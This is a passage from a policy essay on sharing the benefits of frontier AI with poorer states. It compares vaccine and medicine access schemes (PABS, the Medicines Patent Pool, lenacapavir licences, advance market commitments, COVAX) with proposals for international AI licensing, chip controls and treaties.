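Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a research and campaign group that works on access to medicines, thinks both sides are trying to control the wrong thing. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love 2026) argues that withholding samples and data gives countries little reliable power over companies, because several countries may have the same virus and anyone who receives a sequence can pass it on. Tracing a vaccine back to a particular sequence may be technically impractical. Restrictions on data also hinder scientists trying to develop a vaccine quickly.

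In July, Knowledge Ecology International proposed that member countries require a manufacturer to show that it has a binding agreement with WHO on access before it can register or sell a pandemic product in any of them (*IGWG 7*, 2026). The manufacturer would need the agreement even if it had not used the system's samples or sequences. The requirement would cover only products for the pathogen in question, so it would not apply when a company sold the same medicine for another disease.

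This rule is much easier to enforce because medicines regulators already examine vaccines before they go on sale and would only have to check for one more document. It would have applied to a company like Roche, which needed no samples but needed permission to sell its medicine. It would also apply to companies based in countries outside the Agreement. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO, but an American manufacturer that wanted to sell in a member country would still have to sign.

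However, governments would have to be willing to refuse a vaccine. Suppose a company has the only effective vaccine in the third month of a pandemic and has not signed with WHO. A health minister who kept it off the market would be letting citizens die to help people in other countries, and the company would know the minister was unlikely to do that. Governments could avoid this problem by requiring companies to sign before a pandemic, as a condition of selling their other vaccines. KEI's text would not allow that, because it limits the duty to products for the specific pathogen.

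The plan also depends on adoption by countries with valuable markets, whose own companies would often bear the cost. Few large manufacturers could ignore the rule if the European Union adopted it. But if only poor countries did, some companies might not sell there, and those countries would lose the vaccines the rule was supposed to bring them.

### What recipient states could withhold from AI companies

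WHO's members can make manufacturers sign because they hold the flu virus samples that manufacturers need. The viruses keep changing, so manufacturers have to come back for new strains. It is much less clear what a state that accepted limits on frontier AI could withhold from the companies meant to supply it with AI.

It could withhold data, such as hospital records, court archives or recordings of languages with little text online. But AI companies have already trained their models on enormous amounts of public text, and they can't be made to return it. A company that wanted medical records could usually get them from another country. Love's objection to relying on virus samples therefore applies even more strongly here. Recordings of a rare language would be harder to replace, but a company might decide to do without them.

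Some recipient states have land and cheap electricity for data centres. They could grant building permits only to operators that reserve some of their computing power for local hospitals, universities and businesses. The state could check and enforce this condition itself because the buildings and chips would be on its territory. A company could still take its project to a country that asked for less, and many recipient states don't have electricity to spare.

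Access to customers is probably the most promising source of pressure. Governments could adapt KEI's proposal and let a company sell AI services in their countries only if it had a binding contract to supply recipient states. They wouldn't have to find out what data the company had used or where it had trained the model. The participating governments would need to control a large part of the market, as with the ban on uncertified diamonds. A small country acting alone would mainly deny its own people the technology it wanted. The condition would also have little effect on companies that publish their models for anyone to download, as is true of American purchasing rules.

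The recipients could also threaten to end their own restraint by expelling inspectors or starting to train frontier models. Training them would take most recipients years, if they could do it at all, and the companies might not care very much. Their home governments would care more, because they would have made the bargain to keep dangerous AI from spreading. India's similar threat over its American fuel helped persuade President Carter to authorise the Tarapur shipments in 1980, but the private exporter in that case had been willing to supply all along. If an AI company did not want to supply a recipient state, its own government would first have to press it to do so.

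## Patent licences, guaranteed purchases and COVAX: how companies delivered medicines to poorer countries

WHO has not yet had to rely on its flu contracts, but other arrangements for supplying poorer countries have been tested. A drug company can let cheaper manufacturers copy its medicine, donors can promise in advance to pay for a product, and countries can pool their money to buy together, as they did through COVAX during the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies agree to these terms without a government order, but someone usually has to pay.

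### The Medicines Patent Pool

A patent gives its owner the sole right to make and sell an invention in a country, usually for 20 years. The Medicines Patent Pool is a non-profit organisation that Unitaid, a global health agency, created in 2010. It negotiates patent licences with drug companies and grants sublicences to generic manufacturers, which make cheaper copies. Each sublicence lists the countries where the copies may be sold. Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) explain that the patent owners receive low royalties or none, and that competition among the manufacturers reduces prices further. The owners usually give up little income, because they make few sales in those countries.

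In 2014, the company ViiV licensed its HIV drug dolutegravir to the Medicines Patent Pool, and generic versions have since reached 129 countries. By the end of 2025, the pool had licensed 44 products from 22 companies, and generic manufacturers had supplied about 62 billion doses, according to the pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The pool's own contribution is much harder to estimate. Its analysts calculated that the medicines averted about 2.2 million deaths compared with a world where patients had none of these products, and about 62,000 compared with a world without the pool's licences. The smaller figure is the better measure of what those licences achieved, because some patients would have got the medicines anyway, for instance through a company's own licences.

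A patent licence is also not enough for products that are difficult to make. A chemist can often copy a pill from published information, but a vaccine maker needs equipment, practice and help from people who have done it before. The pool and WHO run a programme that teaches manufacturers in 13 countries to make mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna sold against Covid-19. All 13 have had the training, but by the end of 2025 only three or four had reproduced the process in their own plants.

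### Gilead's licences for lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, a drug from the American company Gilead, prevents nearly all HIV infections with two injections a year. In October 2024, eight months before American regulators approved the drug for prevention, Gilead announced royalty-free licences to six generic manufacturers in Egypt, India and Pakistan. It licensed them directly rather than through the Medicines Patent Pool. The manufacturers may sell the drug in 120 countries, most of them poor.

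Lenacapavir costs $28,218 per person per year in the United States, according to *Gilead's Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025), a briefing by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The briefing cites research suggesting that generic manufacturers producing at large scale could charge about $40 and still make a 30 per cent profit.

One of the six, Dr. Reddy's of India, agreed to that price in September 2025. According to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, or CHAI (2025), which helped broker the deal, the company promised to supply the injections for $40 a year from 2027, and the tablets patients take when they start treatment for no more than $17. Treating a new patient would therefore cost at most $57 in the first year, about one five-hundredth of the American price.

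The licences allowed this price, but outside support also helped bring it about. Unitaid, CHAI and a South African research institute gave Dr. Reddy's financial, technical and regulatory support. Another licensed manufacturer, Hetero, received upfront funding and volume guarantees from the Gates Foundation, according to UNAIDS (2025). A manufacturer that has to build a production line for sterile injections wants assurance that somebody will buy them, which free use of a patent does not provide.

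### The countries in between

MSF listed 26 middle-income countries and territories that the licences did not cover, including China, Malaysia, Türkiye, Algeria, Iraq, Brazil and Mexico. Four of them (Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru) had hosted a clinical trial of the drug.

Gilead can charge these countries different prices according to what it thinks each can pay, a practice known as tiered pricing. Supporters argue that rich countries then cover most of the research costs while poor ones pay little more than the cost of production. If a company had to charge one price everywhere, it would probably choose one that the poorest countries could not afford. But a middle-income country may have too high an income to qualify for the licence and still be far too poor to pay the American price. Because prices are often confidential, its health ministry has to negotiate without knowing what neighbouring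 countries pay.

Tiered pricing also requires the company to stop cheap doses from reaching markets where prices are higher. Gilead's licensees must put a unique identifier on every pack and collect sales records from resellers, including the names and addresses of clinics. If doses do reach those markets, Gilead can claim damages and may end the licence. MSF objects that this tracking could expose patients who need secrecy and make it harder to treat refugees who cross borders.

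MSF found no patents in force in ten of the countries excluded from Gilead's licences, but the terms may still prevent licensees from selling there. Some Medicines Patent Pool licences allow sales in any country where no patent blocks them. Where a patent does block sales, a government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make the product without the patent owner's consent, as Colombia did for dolutegravir in 2024. A government that does this still needs a manufacturer that is free to supply the product.

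In September 2026 Gilead offered to sell its own product to 14 Latin American countries outside the licences, including all four trial hosts, through the Pan American Health Organization's joint purchasing funds. It did not announce a price. Two months earlier MSF had complained that the company still refused to sell to the charity directly (*MSF's Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible (2026)*).

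### From a licence to an injection

Gilead agreed to supply its own version at no profit until the generic ones were ready. PEPFAR, the American government's HIV programme, and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, first planned to buy enough for two million people. In April 2026 they raised this to three million by the end of 2028, according to Gilead.

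The first shipments, to Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025, contained only 500 doses, supplied at cost price (Michigan Public, 2025). Gilead was willing to supply South Africa, which has more people living with HIV than any other country, but Michigan Public reported that the United States, one of the main donors, did not plan to fund any doses there.

By April 2026 about 135,000 doses of the HIV prevention drug lenacapavir had reached nine African countries, including South Africa, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. CHAI's *Lenacapavir and long-acting HIV PrEP* (2026) reported that just over 11,000 people had received an injection in the eight countries that had begun giving them, and forecast more than 600,000 people across ten countries by the end of the year. Some of the remaining doses were probably for patients' second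 injections, and some had only just arrived. Clinics also need trained staff and HIV tests before they can start anyone on the drug.

The same month, the Global Fund (2026) invited generic manufacturers to submit their versions for an early quality review. American regulators tentatively approved Dr. Reddy's version in November, and the first shipment reached Zambia on 25 November, according to WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia*. Uganda was due to receive some within days. The generic drug arrived slightly earlier than Dr. Reddy's had promised and 17 months after American regulators approved the original. CHAI says poorer countries often wait a decade or more for a new medicine.

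This is a good result for voluntary licensing, although it is too early to know how many people will get the $40 injection or whether donors will keep paying for it. The result also depended on several organisations that Gilead did not control.

### Paying extra for early doses

Lenacapavir already existed when donors offered its manufacturers volume guarantees. With an advance market commitment, donors can act before a product exists, by promising to subsidise it if it meets set standards and poor countries ask for it. This gives companies a reason to develop the product or build a larger factory, and donors pay nothing if the product fails.

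Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Gavi, an international partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme. Under terms that took effect in 2009, Gavi and the receiving countries would pay at most $3.50 a dose, and the donors would add another $3.50 for early doses. In exchange, manufacturers committed to supply the vaccine for ten years, charging no more than $3.50 a dose once their share of the subsidy ran out.

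One million early doses therefore earned the manufacturer $7 million, half of it from the donors' fund, while one million later doses earned at most $3.5 million.

The size of a company's subsidy depended on how much it agreed to supply. The target was 200 million doses a year. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each began with a contract for 30 million, or 15 per cent of the target, so each qualified for 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. The calculation below shows one such contract at the ceiling price.

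| Doses over ten years | Most the manufacturer received per dose | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First 64.3 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Remaining 235.7 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| All 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

Despite the name, only some of these doses had a guaranteed buyer. Gavi placed firm orders for part of the first three years' supply. After that, the manufacturers took the risk that countries would not want the vaccine.

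By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who had helped to design the purchase commitment, reported in 2020 that it had helped to immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than coverage of rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the vaccines differed in other ways and Gavi might have bought large amounts of pneumococcal vaccine without the commitment.

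MSF and other critics argued that the donors overpaid. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline had almost finished their vaccines by 2009 and expected large profits from rich countries, so the money could hardly have persuaded them to do the research. The two companies later qualified for more than four-fifths of the fund. MSF campaigned for a price of $5 per child, while the three doses each child needs cost $12.75 at the average price in the table.

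The subsidy accounts for only $2.25 of that. Without it, a child's vaccination would still have cost $10.50 at the ceiling price, so the critics' more important complaint is about the ceiling. The scheme's designers had to set it without knowing what the vaccine cost to make, because the companies kept that secret. When the Serum Institute of India entered the market in 2020, it charged about $2 a dose. The scheme's defenders can reply that donors were paying for factory capacity, and that many people would have died during a ten-year wait for a cheaper manufacturer. Both sides may be right. A lower ceiling might have bought the same capacity, but nobody outside the companies could be sure of that in 2009.

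### COVAX's two billion doses

Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, set up COVAX in 2020. They planned for rich and poor countries to buy Covid-19 vaccines together from several manufacturers. Rich members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer members. Every member would receive enough for its most vulnerable people before any member received much more.

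COVAX aimed to deliver two billion Covid-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any Covid-19 vaccine. COVAX reached one billion doses in mid-January 2022 and nearly two billion before it closed at the end of 2023, by which time most people who wanted a vaccine had already had one.

Rich governments started buying Covid-19 vaccines in the spring of 2020, before anyone knew which would work and while COVAX was still raising money. Many paid in advance. By mid-November 2020, countries with about 14 per cent of the world's people had reserved just over half of some 7.5 billion doses on order. Many of these governments also supported COVAX, but did not rely on it for their own supply. Because they had signed contracts earlier, COVAX had to wait behind them when vaccine was scarce.

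**India's halt to exports.** COVAX expected most of its early supply to come from the Serum Institute, which was making AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. The company had delivered about 28 million doses when India held back exports in March 2021, at the start of a wave of infections. That delayed about 90 million doses due in March and April alone, and the Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until late November. COVAX's contract with the company did not bind the Indian government. By May, thousands of Indians were dying every day, and few governments in that position would have allowed the vaccine to be exported.

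Some manufacturers could not make what they had promised. COVAX had hoped for hundreds of millions of doses of Novavax's vaccine, but the company had production problems, and WHO did not authorise any version of the vaccine until December 2021. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson also fell behind. An order from a richer buyer would not have fixed these problems, but other buyers would have had to wait instead.

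Rich countries gave COVAX large numbers of spare doses towards the end of 2021, often at short notice and close to their expiry dates. In December alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because they could not have used them in time. Shortages of refrigerators, syringes and staff made it harder to use doses quickly.

The missing 1.1 billion doses cannot be divided neatly among these causes. India's halt would have done less harm if COVAX had secured equally large suppliers elsewhere, which it might have done if it had been able to pay in early 2020. In September 2021, when COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses, its organisers blamed export bans, bilateral deals, production problems and slow applications for approval, but did not say how much each had contributed to the shortfall.

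### The proposal for a Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a similar buyer for AI, the Frontier AI Collaborative. This partnership of governments and companies would obtain advanced AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. It could buy access from frontier companies, pay them to develop new systems, or build its own. The authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, name Gavi and the Global Fund as possible models and mention Gavi's advance market commitments.

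Ho and colleagues give several reasons why companies might not serve poorer countries well on their own initiative. A model may work poorly in local languages, it may cost too much, or the company may restrict access to protect its secrets and so prevent others from building useful local products. The Collaborative could set fair prices and pay for training and infrastructure. More speculatively, they suggest offering membership to countries that accept stricter AI regulation or limits on military AI. The Collaborative would then provide the benefits that countries receive in return for accepting limits, as in the NPT's bargain.

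An advance market commitment could suit some of this work. Donors could pay a premium for the first uses of a medical model that passed tests in, say, Hausa and Amharic, and the company would then cap later prices. They would pay only for a model that worked and hospitals chose to use. Pooled buying could also get poorer countries computing power sooner, provided the Collaborative had money before the shortage began.

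### A dose is used once

A vaccine manufacturer has no further costs once a child has been vaccinated, but a company that supplies an AI model needs chips and electricity for every answer. A health ministry that used a model for 50 million consultations a year at two cents each would pay $1 million. If the next version did ten times as much computing per answer, the same consultations could cost $10 million. A contract that promised "access" would leave open who pays the difference, so the buyer would need to specify the amount of use and the quality of the answers.

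A patent licence would not remove these costs either, because recipients would still have to pay the data-centre operators that ran the model. A company could let several operators run its model without charging royalties, as Gilead did with its six manufacturers, and competition among the operators would help to keep prices down.

A long-term price ceiling is also risky when costs change quickly. After ten years, the $3.50 ceiling for pneumococcal vaccines looked high because a competitor was charging $2. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training an AI model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. If the cost of running a model fell only tenfold every four years, a ceiling set at today's cost would be about 300 times too high after a decade. It would be better to tie the ceiling to current market prices or renegotiate it every year.

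### The product keeps changing

A vaccine that worked in 2010 was still useful in 2020, but AI companies replace their best models within months. A recipient with ten years of access to a named model might spend most of that time using one its competitors had abandoned, and the company might not want to keep it running. If the recipient instead asked for "the best model", the company would have to agree to give away each new model before knowing what it could do or what it would cost to run.

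Gilead dealt with a simpler version of this problem in September 2026, when it voluntarily extended its six licences to a once-yearly form of lenacapavir that was still in trials (Gilead). The original licences did not cover that form. An AI contract could require similar extensions from the start, such as access to each new model within six months of its general release, unless the model fails a safety test. The parties would have to agree on who runs the test.

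### What the supplier can take back

When India stopped vaccine exports in 2021, recipient countries kept the 28 million doses already delivered, but Claude's foreign users had nothing in reserve when the United States cut off their access in June 2026.

Poorer countries also have a fallback for medicines that they would not have for AI. Patent applications are public and must describe the invention, so a government that issues a compulsory licence can often find a chemist able to make the drug. A closed model's weights are secret, so suspending all the company's patents would not give a recipient state a model to run. Only the company, or a government with power over it, could provide the weights.

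AI would be easier to deliver than medicines in one respect. A data centre with enough chips can start running a new model within hours, and the model needs no refrigeration and does not expire. If a company shifted computing power from rich customers to a recipient state, hospitals there could benefit the same day. But the data centre might be in a country that blocked the service, and the customers who lost computing power would complain at once.

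### Misuse, and whom to leave out

The Collaborative could prevent a remote shut-off by giving recipients the weights, but this would increase the risk of misuse. Medicines rarely pose this choice, because if somebody diverts a box of lenacapavir to a richer country, Gilead loses a sale. Somebody who diverts access to a powerful model might use it to break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. Ho and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to their proposal, because the most useful systems may also be the most dangerous and the easiest to copy.

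Controls on misuse would probably resemble Gilead's measures against diversion, with checks on customers and records of where the product went. MSF's worry about patients' privacy would then apply even more strongly, because a log of questions to a medical model reveals far more about a patient than a serial number on a pack does. The Collaborative might keep these logs in the recipient country and let outside investigators see them only after a serious incident.

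Ho and colleagues also suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only states that join a system of AI rules. Gilead could choose its 120 countries mainly by income and infection rates, whereas the Collaborative would have to judge governments' intentions. The states that supplied the Collaborative's models and money would be tempted to exclude their rivals.

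It would also face the problem that countries cannot always use what they are sent. Only 11,000 people had started lenacapavir when 135,000 doses had arrived, and countries refused vaccines they had no time to use. Ho and colleagues accept that lack of access is only part of what keeps poor communities from benefiting from AI, and they doubt that the Collaborative would be a better use of money than other aid. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with low-risk help, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure. Donors can provide that without a frontier company's consent, but a state that had given up developing frontier AI might reasonably expect more in return.

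## Proposals to license AI companies through certified home states

A fund such as the Frontier AI Collaborative can buy only from companies that want to sell. Other proposals put pressure on the companies' governments instead. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum safety standards and certify the states that enforce them, rather than certifying companies. Certified states would license their own companies and refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified states. They could also stop selling advanced chips to uncertified states.

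The plan leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector and agreements on military AI to take much longer.

### One company's licences

Suppose a company called Aster, based in a medium-sized certified state, wants to train a model using 3 × 10^25 computing operations. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence above a threshold such as 10^24, so Aster would need one. Before training starts, it would have to tell its national regulator what data, methods and chips it will use. Aster or an outside evaluator would also have to assess the risks the model could pose.

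Aster needs a second licence as a company. To get it, Aster must show that its computers are secure and that it has followed the rules before. The data-centre operator that rents chips to Aster also needs a licence, because it has more than 1,000 advanced chips. The operator may not serve unlicensed developers and must report customers who train frontier models, so Aster would have trouble finding anywhere to train if it ignored the regulator.

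After the release, the regulator still oversees who can use the model and how Aster protects the weights from theft. Throughout the process, Aster deals only with its own government and has no obligations to the IAIO. A state too small to staff such a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the state would still have to impose any penalties itself.

### A failed audit

Two years later, IAIO auditors visit Aster's home state. Its law is excellent, but its regulator has only four engineers and has approved every application without testing anything. Trager and colleagues want auditors to judge whether a state can reliably enforce its rules, so a good law is not enough. The IAIO offers help, but the government does nothing, and the state loses its certificate.

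Aster has done everything its regulator asked, but the other members now bar its products. If it earns $2 billion a year, $300 million of it at home, it could lose up to $1.7 billion a year. Other companies would be affected too, because the import rule would apply to "any AI involved in product development". A Korean carmaker that used Aster's model to design its brakes would have to switch to another model or lose foreign customers. If members also restrict chip exports, Aster can't replace its old chips.

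This is hard on Aster, as the Kimberley trade ban was on honest Congolese diamond dealers, but it gives Aster a strong reason to press its government for a better regulator. Aster could also move to a state that still has its certificate. Unlike The Metals Company's turn to the US government, this would put Aster under stricter supervision.

The import ban would be difficult to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped an engineer design a car's brakes, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members could require carmakers to keep records of the models they use, but it would be hard to prove that the records were false. The chip ban is more practical because advanced chips are physical goods made in a few factories.

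Trager and colleagues think the exceptions in world trade law would cover both bans, as long as members do not discriminate arbitrarily. They are less sure about banning a product, such as the carmaker's brakes, because of how it was made, and say only that the exceptions "arguably" extend that far.

### Precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

The plan borrows from three international bodies that check governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.

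The FAA judges the country's regulator rather than each airline, so a careful airline can be penalised for having a weak regulator, as Aster was. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The penalty took more than two years to work, even though Mexico depends heavily on American travellers.

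The International Maritime Organization audits how governments supervise shipping. If a state fails, other countries can detain its ships or refuse them entry to port. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. It assesses both whether a country has passed the right laws and whether it achieves 11 practical outcomes.

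Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This is good evidence that governments respond to the pressure, but not that criminals launder less money, which Trager and colleagues admit is hard to measure. They also point out that air accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried far more passengers. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of the improvement.

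Helping states meet safety standards matters as well as punishing those that don't. After ICAO found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials, and ICAO later declared the problem resolved.

AI would be harder to police this way, because officials can stop an aircraft at an airport but can't stop a model that people use online. Governments also agree more about aviation, since none of them wants aircraft to crash. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the leading powers' interests diverge more over AI.

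### Three other ways to reach the companies

Three later proposals also work through governments. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states that regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous models from outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

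| Proposal | How it reaches a company | What a state risks by staying out or breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The state licenses it, and auditors check the state | Foreign markets for its AI, and possibly chips |
| O'Keefe | The state regulates it, and international experts and other members check the state | Frontier chips and AI models |
| Belfield | The state regulates it, and an international agency monitors the company and its data centres | New advanced chips |
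| Scher and colleagues | The state bans large training runs and some research, and inspectors watch the chips | Chips, then economic sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action to disrupt its AI projects |

The proposals would treat a new model trained with as much computation as GPT-4 very differently. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, according to Belfield. Trager and colleagues would require a licence from regulators for such a model. It would fall below the 10^26 operations that Belfield takes as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Scher and colleagues would ban it, because they would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations, though existing models could still be used.

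Belfield's proposal would restrict the supply of chips to both companies and countries. A government would not let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips unless the company accepted oversight. States in the agreement would not export such chips to any country whose regulation failed the agency's checks. These states could start tracking the chips with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Developers need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so a state could not protect them for long by stockpiling. But cutting off chips would work more slowly than an import ban, because a company could keep selling its current model.

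Future chips might need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working at full speed. Whoever issued the certificates could then stop a company within days by withholding renewal. They could also stop a recipient state's hospitals if those hospitals relied on a data centre that used such chips.

Under Article I of Scher and colleagues' draft, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Read literally, this is a stricter duty than the due diligence that the seabed tribunal required of sponsoring states, because a government with good laws and honest inspectors might still be in breach if a company evaded them.

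Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place unless inspectors could monitor them to detect evasion. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many businesses besides the frontier companies. Governments would also interview AI researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect banned work on better training methods.

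### When a regulator protects a national champion

O'Keefe says his plan would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development and member states regulated them rigorously and in good faith. He doubts that member states will do so. A government may be lenient towards a national champion, a company it considers vital to the country's wealth or security. Its regulator may also come to serve the industry it supervises, which is known as regulatory capture, and the regulator's superiors may be content with this.

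Aviation shows how this kind of licensing can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. An ICAO audit of overall American oversight could easily have missed a fault in one aircraft's software. Foreign regulators could act quickly because they could close their airspace to the plane without anyone's permission.

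Trager and colleagues would let states run their own checks on other countries' AI regulation, as the FAA does in aviation. These checks would be valuable, but the plan also makes a regulator's leniency harder to detect. It keeps IAIO staff away from the most advanced companies so that trade secrets don't leak to rivals, and relies on national regulators to examine the models. IAIO auditors might therefore read a regulator's report on a test without seeing the test. A few companies also hold most of the expertise needed to write standards, so even an honest regulator would have to ask them for help.

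Belfield's agency would be harder to fool because it would monitor companies and might eventually inspect their data centres. But companies would resist. He notes that in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a government could also exempt a favoured company's project from the IAIO's rules by taking it under direct authority and classifying it as military. O'Keefe expects governments to be less willing to regulate their own AI projects than private ones.

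Besides showing favouritism, a government can act in bad faith by being harsh without published rules, as the United States was towards Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic's competitors could not learn from the private settlement what they had to do, and an IAIO auditor would have had no standard to check it against. The United States would fail the kind of audit that Trager and colleagues propose unless Congress overrode President Trump's policy against mandatory licensing.

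### Who pays, and who sets the price

Under O'Keefe's proposal, the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for other members, especially poorer ones. He had earlier helped devise the Windfall Clause, a pledge by companies to share extraordinary profits, but here the duty falls on governments. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe does not say how much each state would pay, and he warns that arms control bodies have often been short of money.

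He also sets no price for the models. Suppose a home state spends $80 million a year to cover four-fifths of the cost of a model for foreign hospitals, and the hospitals pay the remaining $20 million. If the company raises its price by a quarter, the same money buys a fifth less use, even though the home state has kept its promise in full. To prevent this, the home state would have to agree on a price with the company in advance or regulate the price by law.

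Besides safety, Belfield's agency would be responsible for spreading the benefits of AI, for instance by building skills and computing infrastructure in countries that lack them. He mentions two French ideas for financing this work: a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing power in developing countries. Neither would require a frontier company to provide its best model.

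Belfield's most ambitious idea might solve that problem by having the United States, its allies and the leading companies build frontier AI in a joint project. Governments would have a say over the model itself and could promise access with much more confidence. But he compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that paid more got their aircraft earlier. A recipient state that contributed no money might wait a long time.

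Trager and colleagues want the IAIO or a separate body to share safe AI technology and help countries access its benefits. Their proposed licence conditions concern safety and security, but members could add supply obligations. For example, the standards could require each licensed company to reserve two per cent of its computing power for recipient states. A home state that let its companies ignore this condition would risk losing its certificate, so the threat of losing markets would help enforce benefit-sharing as well as the safety rules. Home states would have to accept the condition when they negotiated the standards, and their companies would object.

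In Scher and colleagues' plan, states that accept the ban could receive access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This access would be easier to supply than the newest model, because developers would have stopped training larger models. But the companies would still own many of the data centres and would expect payment for their use.

Every donor would also worry about what would happen if a recipient broke the agreement. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received.

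### If the United States lost its certificate

Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in others. In the stronger version of the scheme, a state must enforce the trade bans to keep its own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish one another because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic unless members agreed to prevent it.

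That could work against Aster's home state, since few members would try hard to save it. But if the United States failed an audit, nearly every member would want to prevent the punishment. Their banks, carmakers and software companies use American models, so a strict ban would stop much of their trade with one another and with the United States. If the European Union refused to enforce the ban, it would have to lose its certificate too, and Japan would then have to bar European products. Members would probably change the rule before that happened. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a key state could set off such a cascade and leave only the weaker version of the agreement, or no agreement at all.

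The chip ban looks more promising in theory. O'Keefe notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines needed to print them. Belfield thinks this gives America's allies real influence. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it would be very reluctant to cut off American companies.

The United States is more used to assessing other countries than to being assessed. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration later abandoned, sorted countries into three groups for AI chip sales, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Other countries had no vote on the rule or its repeal. The IAIO would give them a vote, but Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI. This would help the United States keep its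 certificate.

Scher and colleagues openly accept this imbalance. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs their agreement, and each would also use its own intelligence services to check the other. If one cheated, the other would have to lead the response.

A ban on American AI, if members did enforce it, would penalize recipient states for a regulatory failure in Washington that they could do nothing about. A Kenyan hospital that relied on an American model, for example, would have to give it up, or Kenya could lose its own certificate.

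Members could reduce this damage by copying the FAA's treatment of Mexico. They could refuse only new American models and let customers keep the ones they already used, provided those had passed their safety tests. Because models go out of date so quickly, the penalty would soon affect the United States, but the hospital would have time to find another supplier.

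## Rules and pledges that bind AI companies directly

Under the certification schemes, an AI company answers only to its own government, so if that government loses interest, the company has no obligations to other countries. Governments could instead try to bind companies by treaty or through the markets where they sell, and companies can make promises of their own.

### Whether a treaty can bind a company

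A treaty is an agreement between states or international organisations, so a company cannot become a party just by signing one. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1952, after Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's business. Britain argued that the company's 1933 concession was also a treaty between Britain and Iran, because the League of Nations had helped broker it. The judges held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that they had no jurisdiction over Britain's complaint. If a recipient state signed a supply contract with an AI company, the company's home state would likewise owe nothing under it.

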